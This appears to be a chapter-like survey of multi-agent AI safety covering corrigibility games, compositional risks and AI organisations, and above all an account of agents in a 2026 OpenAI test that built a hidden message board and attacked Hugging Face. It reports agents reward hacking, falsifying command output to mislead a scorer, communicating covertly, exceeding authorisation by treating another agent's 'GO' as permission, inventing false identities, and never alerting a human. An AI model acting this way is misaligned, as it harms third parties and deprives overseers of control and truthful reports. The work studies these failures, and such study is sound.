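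In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) apply the types to AI systems. If language models train on web text that other models wrote, errors can compound in a feedback loop, which is an unstable form of type II. People can stabilise the loop by correcting the errors. Darius and colleagues know of no multi-agent system that shows type IV.

The types describe systems, and Fromm does not prove that any particular system is unpredictable. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on the categories. An engineer can still simulate a type III system many times to estimate how often it fails, even if they can't predict what it will do on a given day.

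### How observation makes a verdict lapse

The formal account compares policies at a single moment, but agents that learn from one another can have different policies a week later. Altmann and colleagues do not discuss this case, so the following conclusion is an inference from their definition.

Suppose robot A uses the aisle and robot B still takes the detour. Each passes its test alone, and the pair passes a joint test. B then learns to use the aisle by watching A, which changes its policy from π_B to π_B′. The joint test showed that F(π_A ⊗ π_B) is true, but it did not cover F(π_A ⊗ π_B′), which is false. A joint test before release would have caught the jam in the two-room task, where the policies were fixed, but it would have missed this one.

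The literature partly supports this inference. Darius and colleagues point out that a system that continues to learn may start to give different outputs for inputs it has seen before. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a more specific danger. When an operator interrupts an agent to prevent harm, the agent may learn to avoid the situations in which interruptions happen. In a group, an agent may also learn this from the interruptions of others, so it could become harder to interrupt even if no one has ever interrupted it.

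For a language-model agent with fixed weights, the policy does not change, but the agent meets contexts that the test did not include. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove how much a test would have to cover in the worst case. If a context holds up to L entries, each with B + 1 possible values, a tester who can only watch how the agent responds must check at least

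(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

contexts to be certain that it is safe. With six entries and ten possible values, that is 1,000,005 contexts. A tester who checks fewer could get identical answers from a safe agent and from one that does something dangerous in a single unchecked context.

The proof uses an agent constructed to pass through every possible context, so it rules out certainty, but ordinary tests can still be useful. Franco and Gershenson also discuss a more practical standard, which counts an agent as acceptably safe if its probability of taking a dangerous action within a set number of steps is below some limit. That probability depends on which inputs the agent is likely to receive, and other agents can change those inputs. In Vaid's experiments, for example, seeing a teammate's accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 7% to 94%. If half of an agent's tasks came with such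 an example and the rest resembled solitary work, it would cheat about half the time. A test on solitary work would give a rate of about 7%, which is correct for those conditions but far too low for this mix of tasks.

### Harmless abilities that combine

A group of agents can lack a property that every member has, even if no agent learns anything. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* with three abilities and one rule. Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the company. Leaking records requires both abilities, so the agents can do it together but not alone. A check that looks for any single ability sufficient for a leak will find nothing wrong.

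Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security specialists have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections of tool use, 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. This shows that such steps are common in ordinary work, but not how often they lead to something forbidden.

The same framework offers a remedy, on which Spera's company has a provisional patent. An auditor pools the abilities of all the agents, adds any new abilities that the pool makes possible, and repeats the second step until there is nothing left to add. A computer can do this quickly if someone has listed the abilities and the rules for combining them. For language-model agents, that list is likely to be incomplete, and observational learning can make it out of date. For example, if the agent that sends email learns to read the records by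 observing the other agent, it can leak them on its own.

### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is *corrigible* if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examined whether a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had earlier analysed some special cases with two players.

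In the version with one agent, the agent can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. If the action goes ahead, the agent and the human both receive its value u, and otherwise both receive 0. The agent is unsure of u. Its belief follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human knows u but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

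1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting is useful to an uncertain agent because the human will probably stop a harmful action. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

If σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects the action to be worth 0.48 waits, because it expects waiting to be worth 0.49, while an agent that expects the action to be worth 0.6 acts without asking.

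Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, with one marketing manager overseeing both. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone, and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table gives what agent 1 expects, followed by what agent 2 expects:

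| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would wait if the other were switched off. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting, so it acts. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Neither can now do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*, the only one in the table. Yet both agents expect more when both wait than when both act. Each acts because, if it waited, the manager might run only the other's campaign, which the waiting agent believes would lose money.

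These agents are very close to the limit of 0.5, but the problem does not depend on that. If each agent expects m from its own campaign and −m from the other's, the formula of Agrawal and colleagues implies that it is an equilibrium for both to act whenever m is above 0.3. Agents with m between 0.3 and 0.5 would still pass the individual test.

Corrigibility carries over if the values of the agents' actions simply add together. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot change which option is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but small departures from addition can break the result. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action waits when alone. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 once the other agent has acted, and it no longer waits.

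An agent's expectations of the others can also decide the outcome. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries' cyber-defence systems facing the same threat. Each system receives 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, it receives 4 and the other receives 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A system should wait only if it thinks the chance of the other waiting is above one in three. Seeing the other act without approval could push its estimate below that level, and it would then act too. This last step is an inference, because Agrawal and colleagues hold beliefs fixed and leave learning from observation to future work.

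The payoffs in both examples are invented, and the agents are idealised calculators that choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. The results therefore prove that individual corrigibility is not enough, but we can't use them to estimate how often real agents would fail in this way. If the agents could communicate, they might agree to wait, or they might mislead one another.

### Organisations of language-model agents

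In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested real models by giving 12 tasks to a single agent and to a group of agents running the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan for a situation where real companies had faced enforcement action, such as raising a regional bank's profits. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In all 12, a less ethical solution could bring better business results.

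With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics score for the consultancy measured how well a proposal followed the developer's published principles. For the software, it measured how much misinformation the recommender chose or how many sepsis cases the system missed. Single agents refused more consultancy tasks, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in the consultancy's ethics scores. Human raters who assessed 74 proposals without knowing their source also preferred the single agents' work, which averaged 0.72 against 0.38 for the groups.

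Judging by the transcripts, dividing up the work appears to have been part of the cause. A manager agent split each task into narrower ones, and ethical limits it left out of them tended to disappear. This resembles the loss that Altmann and colleagues describe, except that here an agent did the splitting at run time. In the news task, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while the groups mostly used a language model with no explicit safeguards.

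Having more agents did not reliably provide a check. Consultancy agents that raised ethical concerns received no answer, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation. The reviewer had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without pointing out the conflict.

The gap did not depend much on how the consultancy was organised, as Shen and colleagues found by sampling 90 different structures. It did depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar gap, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed none overall. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini had trouble working in a group at all, for example because it sent emails in the wrong format. A newer Claude model, Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings:

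| Setting | Groups' ethics score relative to single agents, Opus 4.1 | The same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 |

A developer could not have predicted this pattern by testing single agents. The ethics scores of single agents improved significantly only in the news task, by 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that was the only task where the gap remained. In the other two tasks, single agents scored about the same as before, while the groups improved considerably.

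## How OpenAI's agents learned from one another in the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 worked together instead, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents no way to contact one another, so they could learn from each other only by finding and reading what other agents had left behind.

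Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and an OpenAI technical report gives the details. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

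### Tasks that no model had solved

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve secret data as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to break in. ExploitGym's makers put their share at 30–40%. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks.

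The agents were unusually persistent. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and whose training had targeted persistence and working with other agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Some agents had enough computing power budgeted to keep going for days. OpenAI had also switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

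### A request for help

Agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a shared service where they could leave notes for one another. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded whatever the specified flaw produced. The agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after the task, posted a short note asking for ideas.

The note was a few abbreviated words that an outsider could hardly have understood, but other agents understood such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents' models and tasks were the same or similar. Agents that found the notes also worked out at once how to post their own. Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

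PHASEONE10841 reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, but its own note had started the exchange. An agent in such a group may not be able to tell whether others are copying a behaviour or discovering it independently, even if it is the one being copied.

Early growth slowed, from 53 new agents in the board's first three hours to 23 in the next three. Many later participants came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. They found a busy board with days of accumulated advice, which the first agents had lacked.

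### Conventions that spread and conventions that did not

The agents soon shared habits that nobody had designed for them. They began each message with the same two letters, probably because the tool they used listed entries in reverse alphabetical order and this kept the messages at the top. They agreed on ways to name themselves, label a question or a result, reply to a particular agent and send a file in pieces. By 13 July they had sent over 70,000 messages and files, which Wijk and colleagues sorted with simple text rules:

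| Kind of message, 7–13 July | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait | 3,810 |
| Automatic log entries | 3,115 |

Wijk and colleagues traced the history of the personal inbox more closely than that of any other convention. On the evening of 9 July, one agent set up an inbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent set up its own inbox because it had trouble finding messages in the crowded main list. Wijk and colleagues believe it came up with the idea independently. About eight hours after that, another inbox appeared, and within about seven minutes an agent had looked at it, reasoned that it would adopt "this new convention", and made one too. That was the first clear case of copying they found. A count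 of inboxes alone would have suggested that the idea had spread from the first one.

Whether an invention spread seems to have depended partly on how its inventor presented it. At least three agents apparently worked out a technique for misleading the scorer before the agent that popularised it did. One of them stopped running seconds later, and neither of the others seems to have posted instructions. The agent that popularised the technique posted a ready-to-use package. Other agents quickly imitated it, and at least 30 agents had used the technique by the end of that day. Wijk and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, because the times they reconstructed for these events may be wrong.

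Agents also copied ways of settling disputes. One wanted to replace a shared file whose owner had stopped responding. It recalled how another agent had handled a similar case and followed that example, announcing a countdown and going ahead when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. But some agents followed a convention without fulfilling its purpose. One invited objections to a risky plan but waited only about 40 seconds before proceeding.

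Message signing spread in the same way. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, an agent began signing its messages with a cryptographic key so that others could check who had written them. Within about two and a half hours, 19 agents had published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. Several agents checked the signatures, but at least one acted on a message because it was signed, without checking the signature. Agents that found the board after 13 July copied the practice from this earlier group.

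### Assignments and a handover

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the first request, a new agent announced that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and much more of its budget left, and asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent could take over its research, and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent saw in the file that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one piece of code, and concluded that it didn't need to inspect that code itself. Copying saved it the work of learning something firsthand, as in Rogers' model.

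The successor then became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Other agents specialised without an assignment. Some looked for software weaknesses, some searched for credentials, and some mainly kept the rest informed.

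Wijk and colleagues think that by pooling their work, the agents did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Some experiments were likely to end an agent's run before it could use the result. The board let an agent with little budget left run such an experiment and leave the result for the others. It is hard to judge how much this coordination helped, because the agents never reached their main goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer.

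### Which mistakes the group corrected

Within hours of the first request, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without breaking into anything. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks without having to fool the scorer. PHASEONE10841 passed the mistaken belief to its successor, which organised much of the group's work around it.

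Other mistaken beliefs did not last. The agents' virtual computers sometimes restarted for no apparent reason, and one early theory was that the machines were running out of memory. The theory lost support as more restarts occurred and agents reported cases that did not fit it. When one agent predicted the time of the next wave of restarts, others soon pointed out that it had been wrong.

The agents also learned from a failure. One agent urged another, which had little budget left, to try to force a restart. The second agent agreed, announced its plan, and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others grew concerned and then posted warnings not to repeat the attempt. Agents became much more careful about such attempts.

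The agents could see what happened in all these cases, but they could not see whether a submitted answer had passed, because submitting it ended the agent's run. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect a group to correct its mistakes if new evidence keeps reaching it, but these agents got almost no new evidence about whether submitted answers passed. Some agents had the correct answer for days while they kept looking for a way past the imaginary check.

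### How one success drew in hundreds of agents

This search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, which they thought might hold information about the scorer or solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Others tried to use the credentials or requested access to private data, with little success. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved at this stage.

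At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, an agent confirmed that it could read data from inside a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the result and posted what it had done on the agents' board. Participation rose steeply from about 06:00, and hundreds more agents switched from other projects around noon. By the afternoon, more than 90% of the agents were taking part, and about 60% of the board's traffic was about the attack.

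The last proportion refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of these took part only briefly. The 700 attackers are a smaller share, about 58%, of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board. Both figures can be correct if many of the 1,200 had stopped before 11 July or arrived when the attack was nearly over.

Most of the agents that joined were apparently not following orders. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that only 25 gave a direct assignment or an agreed division of labour as a reason. They did not check these classifications in detail, but the figure suggests that more agents joined because of a public demonstration than because the coordinators recruited them.

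According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Then, at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including every important coordinator of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Other suspicious activity alerted OpenAI on 19 July, and the next day it connected the attack with its own agents.

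### The causes that OpenAI names

OpenAI says four patterns in the agents' behaviour contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. It adds that the safeguards it uses for customers were not in place.

The evidence on impossible tasks is the most direct. The 198 tasks that no model had solved were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Part of this difference may arise because agents stop once they solve their task, so those that cannot solve it spend longer exploring. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board.

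OpenAI traces the communication to training. In a fraction of training tasks, it gives its models an official tool for delegating work to other agents and rewards them for cooperating. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to cooperate. Typically, one agent left a note for its own later use or to test a system, and another found the note and inferred that other agents were present. OpenAI believes the second agent was generalising from its training with the official tool. Training then also rewarded agents for using these improvised channels.

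OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but the same run also rewarded other forms of cheating, any of which could have made a hidden channel more useful.

It is harder to establish that agents adopted one another's goals than that they copied one another's methods. An agent that attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer was still pursuing its own score by a forbidden method. But OpenAI quotes an agent that noticed it had "diverged" from its original task into work for the "swarm". Wijk and colleagues describe another that had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run for an experiment that could help only the other agents. It agreed after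 the other agents pressed it. This is close to goal adoption as defined earlier, although the agent already believed that its own answer would be rejected and so thought it had little to lose.

In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent stopped because it judged that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. It may have adopted the second agent's goal, or it may have mistaken that agent for someone entitled to give permission. Whether the attack was intentional depends partly on what the agents knew and wanted, but either error meant that the first agent's behaviour depended on whoever happened to write to it.

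### Did the board change the agents?

Reading the board may have led agents to do things they would not otherwise have done. Another possibility is that the agents most inclined to cheat were the ones that found it. The participation figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, 1,200 of them were ready to break any rule, and only those 1,200 searched hard enough to find the board. Nearly all the agents on the board would then join an attack as soon as they saw how to, even if reading it had made none of them more willing.

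There is good evidence that the agents that started the board were inclined to cheat before they saw others do it. Most agents that found the shared service were already looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. At least two groups also discovered separately, on the same day, that they could exchange notes there. PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had been using a different part of the service for several hours. If each group could think of exchanging notes on its own, it did not need to see another agent do it first.

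However, that inclination may have come from earlier observation. On 12 May, an agent in training posted the first known request on a message board, asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by late May agents were using information from the board to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI trained the internal research model during this period. OpenAI erased the old messages when it rebuilt the service on 6 July, but anything that training had already reinforced remained in the model's weights. The agents of 8 July soon built a new board, although they could not read the old one.

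The case that exposure changed the agents' behaviour is stronger for later events. The 533 agents in the participation figures had all used the board for hours, and most had not attacked Hugging Face. On 11 July the text they could read changed while their weights stayed the same, and most of them changed their behaviour within the day. A difference between agents that found the board and those that did not cannot explain this change, because all 533 were already using the board.

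Even so, the change has two possible explanations, because the message that there was a way in both gave the agents a method and showed them that others were using it. An agent that had found the same method in an anonymous document might have attacked just as readily. Vaid's comparisons suggested that apparent permission mattered more than the method, but the agents in those comparisons ran on a different model and faced a much smaller temptation.

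Some of the agents' reasoning suggests that the example of others mattered in itself. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents could also restrain one another. One that considered emailing the owner of a private dataset asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent replied that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first dropped the plan. In both cases, though, the agent's written reasoning may not give the real cause of its behaviour.

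Agents responded differently to what they read on the board. OpenAI quotes some that saw the attack under way, called it unethical and refused to take part. If over 90% of the 533 agents joined, fewer than 54 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

The evidence suggests that agents under pressure from impossible tasks, whose training had rewarded improvised cooperation, could start a board without an example to follow. Once the board existed, it gave hundreds of agents methods and opportunities that most would not have found alone. It may also have made them more willing to use those methods, but this is unproven.

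### What a replay would have to compare

A controlled replay could settle much of this. Researchers would take an agent's saved context from just before it first read the board and run the agent from there many times in a sealed simulation. Some copies would find the original board, some an empty one, and some a document that contained the same technical information but didn't mention other agents. If copies with the document attacked as often as copies with the original board, the technical information would be enough to explain the behaviour. If they attacked less often, the presence of other agents would have had an effect of its own.

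Neither of the August reports describes such an experiment. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. OpenAI did run a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, so the tendency to attack depended at least partly on that setup. The test did not measure the effect of other agents, because it did not vary the model's exposure to messages.

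The way OpenAI selected the main set of transcripts limits what anyone can conclude from them. OpenAI searched for agents that had interacted with the board, so there was no comparable group of agents that had never found it. However, Wijk and colleagues could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts, and they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

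The order of events, which matters for deciding who copied whom, is less certain. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a check against known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds. But this check over-represented stretches with many clock readings, and elsewhere an estimate could be off by hours.

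Wijk and colleagues also had far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of how OpenAI's models learned to use hidden channels relies on OpenAI's own analysis.

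### A smaller case at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a similar exchange in its own tests a few weeks later. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

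One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with any other agents working on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and materials it had left behind, which later agents found and used. AISI's summary does not identify the model each agent in this exchange ran on, so it is unclear whether they were all instances of Mythos 5.

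As at OpenAI, a trace on a shared service was enough to connect agents in separate tests. But AISI had given its agents internet access from the start, so they did not have to discover a hidden channel. One agent took most of the unauthorised actions in a sustained effort to complete its task. Although it did not have hundreds of other agents to follow, it went as far as inventing false identities to deceive a software maintainer.

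Difficult tasks also contributed here. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

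## Accidental and intentional unexpected behaviour

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, but the agents may have, since they worked on it for days.

### Whose intention counts

Unexpected behaviour counts as intentional if either an agent or an outsider chose it for its effect. The designer's intention plays no part, because behaviour that the designer intended would not be unexpected. That leaves four combinations:

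| Did an agent choose the effect? | Did an outsider choose it? | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Two delivery robots meet head-on and jam | Accidental |
| Yes | No | Robot A stops in the aisle to delay robot B | Intentional |
| No | Yes | A competitor drives a decoy through the aisle until robot B copies it and causes jams | Intentional |
| Yes | Yes | An outsider leaves a note asking for an empty aisle, and robot B starts turning other robots away | Intentional |

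With the decoy, robot B is only copying a route that seems to work. An investigator who examined B alone would find an accident.

The labels "accidental" and "intentional" apply to individual effects, so one episode can include both. The agent that started OpenAI's message board posted its first note intending to get ideas from other agents, but nothing suggests that it meant to found an organisation of 1,200 agents.

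Hammond and colleagues instead sort failures by the agents' goals. A failure is *miscoordination* when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, *conflict* when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and *collusion* when agents cooperate where people want them to compete. A conflict in this sense can be an accident, as when two agents with different tasks unknowingly overwrite each other's files. The definition above is closer to what lawyers call *direct intent*, which requires that the person wanted the effect. Lawyers also recognise *indirect intent*, which covers side effects that the person knew were almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, even without wanting them.

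### A test of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for direct intent. An agent intended an effect of its action if another action would have been at least as good for the agent had the effect been certain to happen anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were sure to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

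One can also ask whether the agent would have acted the same way if the effect had been impossible. This question is not part of the definition, but Ward and colleagues prove the related result that an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot influence.

Both questions apply to the warehouse. With the same rewards as before (50 for a delivery, −1 per step), a ten-step trip through the aisle earns 40. Halfway along, robot A stops for five steps. Robot B arrives behind it, turns back and takes a longer route, which adds 12 steps to B's trip and reduces its return to 28. In one version, A stops to pick up a second parcel worth 10 points, which raises its own return from 40 to 45. In the other, there is no second parcel, but A's score is its own return minus B's. A then scores 35 − 28 = 7 if it stops and 40 − 40 = 0 if it drives on.

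| Conditions | A collects a second parcel | A is scored on its lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Stop 45, drive on 40 | Stop 7, drive on 0 |
| B loses 12 steps whatever A does | Stop 45, drive on 40 | Stop 7, drive on 12 |
| Nothing can delay B | Stop 45, drive on 40 | Stop −5, drive on 0 |

Stopping is the parcel collector's best choice under all three conditions, so delaying B is not its reason for stopping. The competitor stops only when doing so causes B's delay. The parcel collector's effect on B is accidental even if A knows that B will have to turn back, although a court that applied indirect intent might disagree.

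The competitor wants to delay B only to raise its own score, but the test covers means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to fetch coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has done so. The robot intends to stay on, because it would not resist if it were sure to keep running.

Whether an agent causes an outcome intentionally also depends on its beliefs. In a much-discussed philosophical example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but not intentionally.

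The test needs a refinement for actions with several reasons. Suppose an agent loses 3 points by breaking into a server but expects to get two things worth 5 points each, a description of the scorer and a file of solutions. Breaking in is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 points. If the agent were certain to get the description anyway, staying out would be worth 5, so it would still break in. The same holds for the solutions. An investigator who tested one effect at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent intended neither. If the agent were certain to get both, staying out would be worth 10, and it would stay out. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of effects that together explain the choice.

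Researchers seldom know what an agent values, but they can change its situation and watch what it does. Ward and colleagues apply this method to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so it had not been trying to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them. GPT-4, instructed to make a user say "banana", stopped hinting once the user had said it but carried on if the user said "apple".

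The method can mislead, because changing a language model's prompt may also change what the model believes. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the subject of the text until the user named it. Another possibility is that it had understood all along and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

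The behavioural version of the test also covers a very broad range of systems. A thermostat passes, for example, because it turns off the heating if something else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues think the test best suits systems that reliably choose the best available action as conditions change, and it is unclear how far language models do this.

### What the agents wrote during the Hugging Face incident

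The 100 agents whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify mostly gave several reasons for joining the attack:

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or agreed division of labour | 25 |
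| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

If these labels are roughly right, access to Hugging Face's servers was an intended means to an end, as staying switched on was for the coffee robot. Harm to the company is not among the reasons and was probably a side effect.

The behaviour of the coordinator that took over PHASEONE10841's research resembles a natural version of the test. It hoped that Hugging Face's network was connected to the programs the agents had to break into, which would let them swap in easier versions. It assigned other agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it apparently lost interest in the attack. An agent would behave this way if it had taken part because of the possible connection.

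Other agents' aims were too vague to test in this way. The agent that first managed to run commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had budget to spare for helping others. An investigator would struggle to know which effect to hold fixed for an agent that hopes to find something interesting.

Many agents also knew that the attack was forbidden, which is different from intending its effect. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents frequently said the behaviour was unintended, and found no agent that mistook the attack for part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agent that continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part had also noted that the attack was out of scope. A misunderstanding of the task can't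 explain why such agents took part.

The agent that took another agent's "GO" as authorisation is harder to classify. OpenAI quotes its reaction: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" It intended to run the code, but it may not have known that it lacked authorisation, just as Louis did not know who the pedestrian was. Researchers could rerun the agent with a "GO" that plainly came from an agent with no authority. If it then held back, it had been mistaken about who could give permission, but if it still went ahead, it had not really been concerned with permission.

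Some agents declined to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Another agent refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. So these agents could recognise an ethical limit and act on it, though most did so rarely or only in part.

None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify.

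The clearest evidence that agents intended to deceive is that they falsified the recorded output of their commands in at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small tests. The agents wrote openly that they wanted to mislead the scorer. OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, so the falsified output could not have misled it, but the agents still intended to do so. Agents reasoned about how to deceive people much less often. In one of the few cases, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics.

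### Three agents with incompatible tasks

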